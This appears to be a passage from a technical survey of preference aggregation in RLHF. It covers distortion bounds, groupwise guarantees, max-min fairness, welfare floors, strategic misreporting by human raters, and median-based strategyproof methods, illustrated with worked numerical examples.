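RLHF does much worse when the trained system has to stay close to its starting point. Suppose most people love answer $c$, like $a$ slightly and get nothing from $b$, while a tiny minority likes only $b$. Almost all comparisons involve $c$, which nearly always wins. Because of the minority's votes, $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, so $b$ gets a higher score than $a$. If the starting system almost never writes $c$ and can't change enough to do so, the choice is between $a$ and $b$, and training favors $b$. The resulting distortion can grow exponentially with the consistency of people's choices.

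This construction works only if the compared answers differ greatly from those the starting system usually writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match.

Low distortion doesn't protect minorities. In the original example, Nash learning chooses A, which has the highest average, so its ratio is 1, the best possible, while 10% of people get no benefit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee to groups. For each group on a list, they compare its members' average benefit with what they would get from the best single policy for that group. By this measure, A has a ratio of 1 for the majority and an infinite ratio for the minority.

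Their method avoids the conflict by keeping a separate answer distribution for each group and giving each user a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. In the example, the majority would get A and the minority B, for an average of 0.97, higher than any rule in the table achieves. With enough data, the method matches the optimal distortion bound for every group on the list at once, even when groups overlap. The ratio approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favorite answer.

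The system needs each user's group memberships during both training and use. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups, since a group with 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one with 10%. And separate answers don't help when the same decision must apply to everyone, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to make a weapon.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups. The ratio for the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so most of the improvement over Nash learning came from not favoring the majority's taste. On AI-generated ratings of answers to "Why is the sky blue?", the ratios were 1.07 for their method, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for choosing answers at random. Learning which answers were good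 mattered more in this test because two of the answers being rated were wrong.

### When the worst-off group decides

The main objection to max-min is that it can let one small group make every decision. Suppose policy B gave the majority only 0.02 and the minority 0.01. Max-min would still choose B, so 90% of people would lose almost everything for a tiny gain to the other 10%. A group that is worst off under both policies is a near-dictator, because max-min follows its preference whatever the others want.

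The group's size makes no difference, even if the minority is 1% of raters or a single person whom the clustering put in their own group. So whoever chooses the number of groups has a lot of influence over who gets protection.

One reply is that the rule is meant to give the worst-off group this power. Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which holds that society should maximize the benefit of its worst-off members. The group's power is also limited, because it loses priority once another group is worse off.

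Welfare floors are a different response, since they let a developer see how much a higher floor would lower the average benefit and decide against it. In the harsher example, raising the minority's floor by 0.001 would lower the average benefit by 0.088. A developer could reasonably reject that trade but accept the one in the original example, where raising the floor by 0.1 lowers the average by 0.016.

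Defenders of these methods can also point out that pooled training weights raters' preferences too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes MaxMin-RLHF and similar methods as making the rule for combining preferences more explicit. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede that floors and weights concentrate power in whoever sets them, but say that ordinary RLHF already fixes the weights through who enters the labeling pool.

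### Raters who exaggerate

If a method gives extra weight to people who appear badly off, everyone has a reason to appear that way. Suppose max-min treats each of 100 raters as a separate group, and one member of the majority gets 0.8 from B but answers as if they got −0.1. Because of these false answers, the worst-off rater appears to get −0.1 under B and 0 under A, so the rule chooses A, which leaves ten other raters with nothing.

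*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF is open to this kind of manipulation. In its example, one of two raters lies about a feature of the answers, which raises the liar's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to 0.375. Larger groups offer some protection, because the reward model averages the liar's comparisons with those of honest members. Welfare floors also give raters a reason to lie, since the extra weight goes to anyone who seems to fall below the floor.

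Rules that maximize the average can also be manipulated. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that one lying rater can destroy almost all the benefit under Pessimistic Social Welfare by claiming the strongest allowed preference for a feature that nobody cares about. In their construction, the honest raters' preferences are so weak that together they only just equal one preference of maximum strength, and the attack would fail if those preferences were stronger.

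Population-proportional alignment limits the gains from misreporting but doesn't rule them out. In the film experiment, a group that misreported its ranking raised its favorite's chances by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 under Nash learning. At one setting of the proportional method, the gain was 0.09 points.

Completely removing the incentive to lie can greatly reduce the average benefit to raters. A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by lying, and Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit. Suppose ten raters each get 1 from their own favorite answer, 0 from anyone else's favorite, and 0.99 from a shared second choice. A random dictatorship, which picks one rater at random and uses their favorite, is strategyproof, but it gives each rater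 an average of only 0.1, while the shared second choice would give everyone 0.99.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for a method that is almost strategyproof under extra assumptions. It works in four steps:

1. Fit a separate reward to each rater's comparisons, as a weighted sum of features.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each rater, given how little data there is.
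3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, allowing for every plausible combination.
4. Choose the policy that does best in the worst of these cases.

Using the median gives raters little reason to exaggerate. Suppose five raters put weights of −1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 on length. The average is 0.12 and the median is 0.3. If the first rater claims −10 instead of −1, the average drops to −1.68, which would make the system prefer short answers, but the median stays at 0.3. Raters can still gain a little from lying, because errors in estimating the weights can change a median's sign, but that gain shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

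But the median treats sincere strong feelings the same as exaggerated ones. In the example, 90 raters prefer A by 0.2 and ten prefer B by 0.7. The median rater prefers A by 0.2, and would still do so if B saved the ten from a disaster. A method that ignores how strongly people object can't give extra help to those who have good reason to.

The median can also lower the average benefit. If the minority makes up 25% of raters, B is better on average, but the median still favors A. Kleine Buening and colleagues guarantee that the loss disappears with enough raters and comparisons, but only if the median taste approaches the average taste, as it does when tastes are spread symmetrically. In this example they aren't, and adding raters in the same proportions would not move the median.

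The guarantee also assumes that the system can adjust each feature independently, for example by adding sources without making an answer longer. Leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the data cover the possible answers, the limit on the lost benefit has the form

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + C_2\,k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of raters, $n$ the number of comparisons from each rater, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term steady when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to supply four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total. The factor of $k$ remains even if all the raters have identical tastes.
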